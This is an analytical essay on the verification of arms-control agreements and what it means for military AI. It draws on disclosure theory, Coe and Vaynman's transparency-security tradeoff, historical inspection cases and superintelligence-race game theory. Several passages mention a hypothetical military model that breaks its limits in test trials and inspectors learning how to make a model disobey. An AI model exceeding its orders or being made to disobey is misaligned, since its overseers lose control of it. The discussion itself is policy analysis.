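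*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) models a similar problem in trade, where the person who receives information can't commit in advance to a response. Suppose a buyer can prove that a painting is worth $800 to her. A seller who sees the proof will charge $800, so she gains nothing by showing it. She would show it to a seller who could commit to not raising the price.

She might still gain by revealing part of the truth. Suppose that buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, so that a seller who knows nothing else charges $500. If buyers with values below $500 prove only that their values are in that range, the seller's best price for them is $250. Those with values between $250 and $500 will now buy the painting, so the seller makes more sales. Ali and colleagues found that such games can end in silence, partial disclosure or the full disclosure that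 unraveling produces.

An inspection agreement at 0.7 in the mild case is also a partial disclosure, and it works for a similar reason. The other side learns enough to make a deal worthwhile but too little to take full advantage. An arms agreement is harder to arrange because the arming state has to reveal enough to meet the transparency requirement, whereas the buyer can reveal as little as she likes.

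If an agreement fails because a commitment is missing, a way of making commitments should solve the problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies players who can bind themselves to disclose private information only if certain conditions hold. It describes cases in which conditional disclosure leads to full cooperation and unconditional disclosure does not. The paper builds on earlier work about programs that can read each other's code before acting. Governments can't inspect each other's intentions this way, so for them the result mostly helps identify what their agreements are missing.

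### A fixed fact and a hidden action

The two theories deal with different kinds of secret. In disclosure theory, the secret is a result that exists before anyone decides whether to publish it. The cyber command's model broke its limits in 3 of 1,000 trials, and publishing that number can't change it. In Coe and Vaynman's game, the secret is something the arming state may do later. Inspection is meant to discourage it, so if the deal works, the inspectors never find anything.

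This is why a moderate chance of detection can be enough for an arms agreement. In the example, a 60% chance of being caught deters cheating, even though one visit that found nothing would be weak evidence that the state was innocent. A published result, by contrast, may fully convince the rival that the model obeyed in the tests, but the command could replace the model a month later. Two states that agreed to limits on their military AI would need evidence about the model each had tested and some continuing check that it was the one in use.

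The theories also differ on what a rival can infer from silence. In one, a rival has reason to lower its estimate when a state withholds a result. In Coe and Vaynman's game, the monitor learns nothing new when a state refuses inspections, because both sides already know how valuable the weapon would be and how much inspections would expose.

It is a strong assumption that both sides know the disclosure cost, because a state usually knows much better than its rival which secrets an inspector might discover. Bertomeu and colleagues model a sender that alone knows its disclosure cost, and argue that this is more realistic because outsiders rarely know what a company has to lose. They show that the fixed-cost model is a special case of theirs. Dye's model, in which a sender may have no result to disclose, is another special case, because having no result has the same effect as an infinite disclosure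 cost. In an arms negotiation, a monitor that underestimates the other side's disclosure cost may mistake an honest refusal for proof of cheating.

### How much depends on the other assumptions

Only one state arms in the main version of the game, which is unrealistic for two military powers developing AI. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect, and get much the same results. The savings from a closed deal then have to outweigh both states' temptations, so each needs good intelligence about the other. An open deal is possible only if the tradeoff is mild enough for both, so a country with few secrets can't make up for a rival with many by accepting more inspections itself.

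Inspectors in the game sometimes miss cheating but never report it by mistake. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, although deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. If a state that complied faced even a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and any alarm ended the agreement, the agreement would have about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. False alarms could be a particular problem for an agreement about AI, since a model that exceeds its orders by accident may look like one whose owners have secretly removed its limits.

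In the game, a state can also return to secrecy by expelling the inspectors, which restores the prospects in a conflict that it had before it admitted them. That assumption is reasonable if the inspectors mainly learned where some mobile missiles were parked that week. It is much less reasonable if they learned how to make an AI model disobey, because they will remember the flaw after they leave. A government that expected its rival to keep this advantage would be more reluctant to admit inspectors at all.

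Coe and Vaynman leave out the possibility that inspectors will find a state stronger than the monitor thought, which could discourage an attack. They reason that a state would already have revealed any fact that was to its advantage. In effect, they assume that unraveling has already brought out the good news. This is the assumption that fits least well with disclosure theory, because in Verrecchia's model a cost of disclosure can keep good news secret too. Coe and Vaynman themselves cite work by Slantchev and by David Lindsey on states that hide their strength so that opponents won't prepare for it.

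Relaxing this assumption could make some agreements easier to reach. If inspectors confirmed that the cyber command's model obeys orders, the command would have confirmation it couldn't easily get by publishing, and the rival would be less afraid of an accidental attack. That benefit would partly offset the security risk of admitting the inspectors. But if they also learned how to defend against the model, the benefit would be small and the command would probably still refuse to admit them.

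## Does the history of arms control bear the theory out?

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three arms races: the American effort to disarm Iraq after 1991, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They predict that hostile states will reach a closed deal when spies can see enough, an open deal when inspectors are necessary but would learn little else, and no deal when inspectors would learn too much. They also predict that some states will refuse inspections even though they are breaking no rules. How often that happens matters to any government trying to interpret a rival's silence about its AI tests.

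### Iraq and the palaces

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Under Resolution 687, as the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to declare all its programs, inspectors would check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift economic sanctions. The burden of proof was on Iraq. A UN commission, UNSCOM, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for nuclear weapons.

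Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. No inspectors watched, so they could not confirm what was gone. Iraq also kept lying to hide most of its biological weapons program and parts of its nuclear program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. That August, Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully. A later CIA review, which PJ Media (2012) quotes, concluded that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of that year.

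Iraqi officials still obstructed inspectors. To explain why, Coe and Vaynman draw on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who argued in 2018 that Saddam was protecting himself. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization both concealed the weapons programs and guarded Saddam, so inspectors who interviewed its staff about the weapons would also have learned about his protection. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

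Saddam had good reason to be afraid. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organizations the inspectors had been investigating.

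American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a favorite Iraqi tactic of delaying inspectors for an hour or two while staff cleaned out a site. American analysts came to assume that the regime always lied, and that it did so because it had weapons. Some analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his safety, but senior officials gave this little weight. The CIA review published by the National Security Archive faulted the agency's analysts for failing to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would.

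The analysts' suspicion was reasonable at first, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, but nothing could correct it. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they expected little because Iraq was good at hiding things. Iraq's obstruction should have changed their view much less than it did. If a guilty Iraq was certain to obstruct, and an innocent one had an 80% chance of doing so to protect Saddam, obstruction would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to only 56%.

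Saddam made a similar mistake. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew the state of his programs and felt that the United States must know it too. His mistake fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which both sides know how much inspections would expose. They acknowledge that Washington was largely unaware of how dangerous inspections were to Saddam. A monitor that understood the danger would not have taken his refusal as an admission of guilt. Iraq still illustrates the tradeoff, but the disclosure models in which only the sender knows how much disclosure would harm it fit the case better than theirs does.

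### Was Iraq bluffing?

The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons. He told the FBI something like this after his capture, in interviews that the National Security Archive (2009) posted online. According to an agent's notes from June 2004, quoted in the Spokesman-Review, the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors return. Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz searched for evidence of a bluff and found none, but did find a great deal of evidence against it.

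The interviews also support the idea that Saddam was bluffing less than the headlines suggested. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, Saddam said the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do Iraq the most damage. A fear that inspectors will expose targets is the same tradeoff between transparency and security, except that the threat comes from a neighbor instead of the monitor. Saddam also had a motive to tell his captors that he had been defending his country rather than hiding from his own people. The recordings of his meetings are better evidence because he made them before the war, for his own use.

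*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different account. If Iraq revealed more about its old programs, it confirmed that it had been lying, which made the Council less likely to lift sanctions. If it denied everything, the sanctions also stayed. Saddam also had poor control over his subordinates, who did not always obey orders to cooperate. On this account, a promise to stay out of the palaces would not have been enough, because Iraq also needed a way to admit past cheating without being punished for the admission.

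Both accounts can be partly right. Koblentz's explains which sites Iraq protected, and Braut-Hegghammer's helps explain why Iraq looked guilty even where Saddam wanted to cooperate. A government with an embarrassing record of AI tests could face the same dilemma, because releasing accurate results might mean admitting that it had published false ones before.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They point out that after the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group settled the weapons question at modest cost. But the group could go where it liked because the regime had already fallen. It is also harder to explain why the United States invaded in March 2003, even though Iraq had readmitted inspectors the previous November and let them into presidential palaces.

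Their best reply is that a few months of access under threat of invasion could not guarantee Iraq's future behavior. Saddam did plan to restart the programs once sanctions ended, so Washington would have needed permanent inspections. Whether those would have been enough depends on why the United States went to war, which scholars still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into a security school, which emphasizes weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, full inspections might have removed the main public argument for the war but not the motive.

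### Battleships, aircraft and empty warehouses

The evidence for the theory is clearer between the world wars, when the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships without providing for inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" before long. Spies could not detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty considered small violations unimportant. These closed deals held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

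Governments also discussed limiting armies and air forces, but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army with men it had already trained. Outside observers could not distinguish military from civilian strength just by looking.

Inspection could have worked better. The Treaty of Versailles had imposed intrusive supervision on Germany after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that it worked. France insisted on similar inspections as part of any wider agreement. Germany had been unable to refuse supervision because it had lost the war, but the victors were free to refuse inspections, and Britain did.

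Britain was afraid that inspectors would find too few weapons. The Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The cabinet was worried that even France, a friendly country, would find out. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and if the French government had seen how low the stocks were, it would have realized how little the promise was worth. The United States was similarly worried that Japan might learn how weakly defended the Philippines were.

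A French official who took British refusal as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong, because Britain was hiding weakness. Refusal can conceal weakness as well as cheating, and an observer who assumes cheating may start arming against a threat that does not exist. Similarly, a government might withhold its safety evaluations because its model is unimpressive, while its rival assumes the model is formidable.

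Coe and Vaynman found little support, in the British and American records they examined, for the idea that governments had instead tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Governments argued about the distinction, but each claimed that the weapons it relied on were defensive. Coe and Vaynman don't rule out that governments limited battleships partly because the ships were so expensive. In their model, a deal is easier to reach when it saves more money. The ships' visibility and their cost both favored agreement, and these cases can't show how much each contributed.

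The treaties also ended for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Everyone could still count the ships, but by the late 1930s political changes in Germany and Japan had turned both countries against the limits.

### What satellites changed

American officials recognized the tradeoff from the start of the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA studied the possibility of the United States and the Soviet Union inspecting each other's forces. It concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets. It then tried to work out which side would learn more. It expected the Soviets to learn a great deal about atomic research, where their intelligence was poor. It expected the Americans to learn more about ordinary conditions, such as the quality of Soviet training and equipment, because Soviet society was closed.

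The Soviet government reached a similar view. In 1959 it told the UN that a country would hesitate to admit inspectors while it still had weapons to protect. It suggested disarming in stages and expanding inspection at each stage, so that inspectors would gain more access as countries had fewer weapons left to protect.

The table shows several negotiations described in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix.

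| Negotiation | Monitoring under discussion | What it might have exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Flights over each other's territory | Bases and other targets | Soviet refusal |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Inspections in Antarctica | Almost nothing of military value | Agreement with inspections |
| Test ban, 1957–1963 | Visits to places where a tremor might have been a nuclear test | Other secrets on Soviet territory | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground |
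| Missile freeze, 1964 | Inspections of missile production and other sites | Warhead and missile design | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | Nothing beyond what satellites already saw | Limits on launchers |

The Antarctic Treaty is a small but useful case. The Soviet Union accepted inspections there, which suggests that it didn't reject them elsewhere out of ideology or habit. The test ban is also good evidence, because it left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required on-site visits, after the two sides failed to agree on those visits.

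Coe and Vaynman focus most on the contrast between the freeze and SALT I, the first treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In 1964 the United States proposed to hold missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviets refused. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because inspectors might have learned about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defenses. Eight years later, the two governments agreed on limits they could check from space. Satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so the treaty limited launchers instead.

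This comparison is weaker than it looks. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the change may be due to better coverage, but not to the existence of satellites alone. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in number of weapons, as Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote, whereas by 1972 it had largely caught up. Even with perfect intelligence about American forces, a Soviet leader would have had a good reason to reject the 1964 proposal and accept the 1972 one.

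The United States also sometimes proposed inspections for show. It would not have considered them safe for itself, but it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. An outsider would have been wrong to take the Soviet refusal as a sign of guilt or the American proposal as a sign of innocence.

### The sensor at the factory gate

Coe and Vaynman's main example of an open deal is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites were not enough this time, because the missiles were small and traveled on vehicles that could move at night. Each side needed inspectors on the ground to be confident that the other was not keeping or building any.

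The United States at first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspection, which would have given inspectors nearly free access to any site connected with missiles. Officials gradually realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because in theory it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

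One Soviet factory posed a particularly difficult problem because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had identical first stages. If American inspectors opened every container that left the factory, they would catch any banned missile but also see the details of the permitted one.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on a way around this and built a full-scale demonstration site. The eventual method used an X-ray sensor at the factory exit. The two missiles had second stages of different dimensions, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside a closed container by measuring its second stage with the sensor, without seeing how the missile worked. The treaty let each side continuously monitor one production facility on the other's territory for 13 years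 and make several kinds of visit to declared sites, but it did not let inspectors go wherever they liked. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, which American officials accepted because they expected to detect enough of them.

The sensor did not end the suspicion. Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimeters more than the agreement allowed. They had agreed to reveal one measurement, and even a slightly larger image might have revealed another.

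The Soviet leaders' change of mind was at least as important as the technology. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganized divisions. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the opposition to inspections had basically been an attempt to hide weaknesses. By 1987, Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was further than the Americans wanted to go.

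Here too, refusal had concealed something other than the violation outsiders suspected. But the Soviets did cheat on other agreements. They ran an enormous biological weapons program, and their development of the SS-25 itself violated an earlier treaty, SALT II, according to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021). Because the Soviets refused some inspections to hide violations and others to hide incompetence, Washington could not tell from a refusal alone which they were hiding.

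Coe and Vaynman argue that the first round of INF talks failed because inspections seemed too revealing, and the second succeeded once they seemed safe. Their explanation of the second round is much better supported. Much of their evidence of American alarm comes from 1987 and 1988, after agreement had become a real possibility. The first round ended in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out as the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. At that point the two sides still disagreed widely about how many missiles each could keep. Verification became the main obstacle only after they had settled most other issues.

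### The germ laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention is the case closest to AI safety testing, though Coe and Vaynman hardly discuss it. It had no means of verification, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to provide some. Their 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants, among other facilities. Inspectors would have made short visits to some of these and could have investigated suspected violations. The host country could have restricted what inspectors saw to protect secrets.

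On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other governments in Geneva that the United States could not accept the draft and that further changes would not make it acceptable. He argued that the draft would not make cheating easier to detect, since legitimate laboratories use much the same equipment as weapons laboratories, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was saying that the visits would meet neither the transparency requirement nor the security requirement.

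The appendix cites a history of the Soviet program by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States had already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefense work. The United States had discovered the Soviet program and was not sure that Russia had shut it down, but it gave up a chance to inspect Russian laboratories in order to keep foreign inspectors out of its own.

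Biodefense work, like a dangerous-capability evaluation, is sensitive because its results can also help an attacker. To learn whether a vaccine would protect soldiers, for example, researchers may have to study the germs most likely to defeat it. In September 2001, Americans learned that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it worked. The Pentagon had also assembled a small germ production plant from parts on the open market, to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The government called this work defensive, but an inspector who found it without an explanation could reasonably have reported a violation.

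A Russian analyst who applied Washington's reasoning about Iraq to the United States would have concluded from the American refusal that the country had a secret weapons program. The refusal was poor evidence of one, because a government with a large and entirely defensive program would also have had reasons to refuse. But it left other countries without a good way to tell whether the United States had a secret weapons program.

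Disclosure in this case also threatened both the government's military secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. The same is largely true of AI, where private companies own most of the leading models. It is hard to say which concern mattered more, though Wasil and colleagues emphasize the proprietary information. European governments with biodefense programs and large drug industries were willing to accept the protocol, so the tradeoff did not obviously rule out an agreement. The United States had more biodefense work to expose, but its government may also have valued the agreement less.

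### How much can chosen cases prove?

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the tradeoff caused 40% of the spending or made 40% of attempts at arms control fail. The figure includes everything the rivals spent, whatever the reason, and the Cold War probably makes up much of it.

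They say they chose the cases because the periods, weapons and governments differ widely, which is a sensible way to see whether an idea applies beyond one setting. For Iraq and the interwar years, they considered essentially all the deals the governments could have made. The Cold War had many more, so they picked two pairs of negotiations and some shorter examples. Other researchers might have picked pairs that fit the theory less well. A handful of cases can show that the tradeoff sometimes prevents agreement, but not how often.

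A deeper problem is how to judge when inspections reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman rely mainly on what officials believed, which is reasonable because officials make the decisions, but beliefs about secrecy can change for political reasons. Coe and Vaynman treat Britain's empty warehouses as a military secret and the Soviet army's disorganization as mostly an embarrassment, yet an enemy could have exploited either weakness. Akhromeev evidently thought the Soviet weaknesses mattered. If Mikhail Gorbachev had not wanted a treaty, the Politburo might have agreed with Akhromeev, and the case would now count as a severe tradeoff.

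Egel and Vaynman accept that perceptions change and treat this as an opportunity. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system, but that fear had weakened by the mid-1980s. Governments can also revise their view of how much they need to see. Joint American and Soviet experiments on monitoring nuclear tests changed both sides' conclusions about what their instruments could measure. Allowing for such changes makes the theory more useful to negotiators but harder to test, because someone can explain almost any success afterward by saying the tradeoff had become milder.

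### Other reasons arms control is rare

Many accounts of the Cold War blame domestic politics for the difficulty of reaching arms control agreements. Hawks in Washington thought the Soviets would cheat and rejected agreements with weak monitoring, while doves were willing to accept less. Coe and Vaynman reply that this disagreement was really about the tradeoff between transparency and security. If inspections had revealed only whether each side was complying, the two governments could have adopted whatever monitoring the most suspicious hawk demanded.

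That answers hawks who worry about cheating, but not politicians who oppose a deal for other reasons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must want an agreement in principle before monitoring becomes the obstacle, and that the great powers did not seem to want one. A government that looks eager may have to make concessions elsewhere to get the deal, so each side waits. For example, Russian officials might hold back on nuclear talks to get better terms on Ukraine, and some members of Congress would probably oppose any concession to Russia. Weisiger notes that only the Cuban Missile Crisis made the danger of nuclear war vivid enough to overcome such calculations.

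Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that arms control fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to replace it, and are building up their militaries to do so. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The hostility that gives countries a reason to limit their weapons also prevents them from agreeing on limits.

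Coe and Vaynman already assume in their model that the two sides want different things. Even a government that hopes to dominate its neighbors should prefer to get the same result without paying for an arms race. Egel and Vaynman add that adversaries have reached agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad, and that they don't need to trust each other as long as each expects to benefit. They cite SALT I as a product of better relations and the INF Treaty as a product of tense ones. The INF example is debatable, since relations had begun to improve after Gorbachev took power in 1985, but the United States did sign the treaty while still accusing the Soviets of violating earlier ones.

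Trachtenberg could accept all this and still object that the agreements did America little good. He points out that the Soviet Union's greatest buildup of large missiles for attacking American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and that Russia later violated the INF Treaty, leading President Trump to withdraw. He is questioning whether agreements are worth having, whereas Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so rarely make them. Trachtenberg's claim that such agreements "must" fail is hard to reconcile with decades of limits that both sides mostly observed.

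His argument is stronger when the two governments disagree about who would win the race. In the model, both sides foresee what arming would achieve and can divide the gains without arming. If each expects to win, neither will accept terms that the other considers fair, and even an inspection system that exposed no secrets would not help. Governments competing over a new technology are especially likely to disagree about this, because nobody has much experience of what it can do.

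The historical record is also biased toward disputes about monitoring. Governments that negotiate for years leave proposals, objections and memoirs about inspections, while those that never wanted a deal leave much less because they had no reason to plan inspections. A researcher who studies only negotiations will therefore find the tradeoff in a larger share of cases than one who could also count the cases where nobody sought an agreement.

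## How severe is the tradeoff for AI?

The great powers could limit battleships without inspectors, but in 80 years they have not agreed on a way to inspect germ laboratories. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace differences like this to two features of the technology. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they look at how the two uses relate.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, where their owners put them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy armor and large guns that no merchant ship needs, but a microbe in a vaccine plant may be identical to one in a weapons plant. Inspectors need more transparency when the uses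 are harder to tell apart.

Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply new users can adopt it. Inspectors who come to see one use of a common technology also see others. A different weapon may contain the same parts or be parked in the same hangar, and a civilian factory can reveal how many weapons a country could build in a war. High integration therefore lowers the security requirement, which is the most monitoring a deal can survive.

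Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category as they developed, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a deal. Two cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections are risky, but spies can often do the job. Sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft |
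| **Hard to distinguish** | A deal needs intrusive inspections, which states can often tolerate. Six cases, including nuclear technology | A "dead zone" for agreements. Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

A nuclear power program uses much the same equipment as a bomb program, yet most countries allow nuclear inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not warn of a wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

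Space technology went from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognize a weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to list the Space Shuttle as a banned anti-satellite weapon. The Americans said it was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but by then both countries' armed forces and many businesses depended on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility alone cannot explain the failures, because the same two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in 1979 and the INF Treaty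 in 1987.

The two dimensions suggest another reason why SALT I succeeded where the missile freeze of 1964 had failed. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space program and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. Coe and Vaynman credited satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

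Four of the five technologies in the dead zone led to no agreement, and the fifth led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The record is consistent, but five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe both invented the categories and sorted the cases into them. The categories also leave out differences between military uses. In the INF talks, the difficulty was telling a banned missile from a permitted one, and both were weapons. An agreement that let military AI defend networks but not attack them would face the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws in the network.

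### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments will refuse that access because many other weapons and products will depend on similar systems.

This is a forecast, since AI is not one of their 24 technologies. They left out anything that only enables or improves weapons, such as electricity, because states have little to gain from limiting it, so the lack of a treaty is little evidence about inspections. They also describe AI as an enabling technology, which weakens the comparison for AI in general. This matters less for the hypothetical cyber command's model, because cyber weapons are among their cases.

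Events in 2026 support the forecast. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) quotes the company describing Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with safeguards lifted in some areas. The restricted version therefore came from the same development process as the consumer product, and converting one into the other meant changing the safeguards. Mythos models went to about 200 organizations, including the US government. Because the two versions differed only in deployment, a foreign observer would have had to find out who was using which one.

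AI is also becoming integrated quickly. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the US government put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military evidently wanted a commercial product enough to fight over the terms. An inspector who studied the military's copy would learn a great deal about the commercial version, and customers would learn something about the military's copy by studying their own.

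Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like this, governments should make agreements about behavior instead of capabilities, and watch for the effects of what the other side does. A government would discover a violation only after the damage, but nobody would have to open a laboratory to inspectors. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions is a rule about behavior. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after their talks. Compliance would be hard to monitor by watching effects, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a machine chose the target.

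### Could superintelligence be an exception?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail on both dimensions. They think an agreement could work if it covered only projects to build artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Their argument starts from the case for racing to build such a system, which holds only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival that is losing has a reason to attack before the project is finished, and a winner that loses control of the system has created something stronger than any army. Even a system under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would prefer no race, as long as it believes the other is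 holding back too.

They illustrate this with a game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when

p > 1/9.

An 11% chance is enough, so verification can be quite poor. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

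Katzke and Futerman then apply Vaynman and Volpe's dimensions. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, so it would stand out from most civilian AI work. No army or business can depend on the system until someone has built it. Katzke and Futerman think states could protect their other secrets with "relatively minor efforts", such as keeping the training computers separate from those that run military AI.

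The argument is weakest in assuming that the project stays separate. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The more large data centers companies build for ordinary business, the less a project stands out. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

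The project would also probably be connected to the economy before it succeeded. The leading developers are working toward more powerful systems through a series of models that they use and sell along the way. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an opinion article, describes how a new model spends months inside the company before release, and argues that companies will increasingly keep their best models for their own research. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to use their most sophisticated models to train the next ones. Inspectors at such a company would find the forbidden research mixed with its most valuable commercial work. Moving the military's computers to another building would hide the military's data, but not the methods and models it shares with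 the company.

The assumption fits a secret government project much better than a company that reaches the same point one product at a time. So Katzke and Futerman may be right about a literal Manhattan Project but wrong about such a company.

Their other argument is that the stakes are so high that governments would accept some exposure. High stakes also make cheating more tempting, unless the cheater expects to be ruined along with everyone else. If a government thinks it could control a superintelligence, and so values winning alone at 12 instead of 2, racing is better no matter how sure it is that the rival will hold back. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* quotes Trump's answer to a question about a coordinated slowdown: "We're leading China in AI... and frankly I want to keep it that way." Trump may therefore not see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman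 do.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is also fairly hopeful, for more practical reasons. Governments that agreed to rules on large training runs might have to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker thinks other secrecy concerns would be no worse than the ones states accepted in nuclear arms control, provided engineers develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them.

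Baker gives the example of a rule that would require a state to stop training a model once the model's offensive cyber skills reached a set level on an agreed test. Inspecting the chips might confirm which model the state had trained and how, but someone would still have to see the test score to know whether the state had to stop.

### When the proof is the secret

Vaynman and Volpe report that, in the INF case, American and Soviet officials worried that inspectors might see other weapons and factories on the way to the missiles. Inspectors only had to verify whether a container held a banned missile. Because the secrets were separate from that fact, a narrow sensor and limits on visits could protect them.

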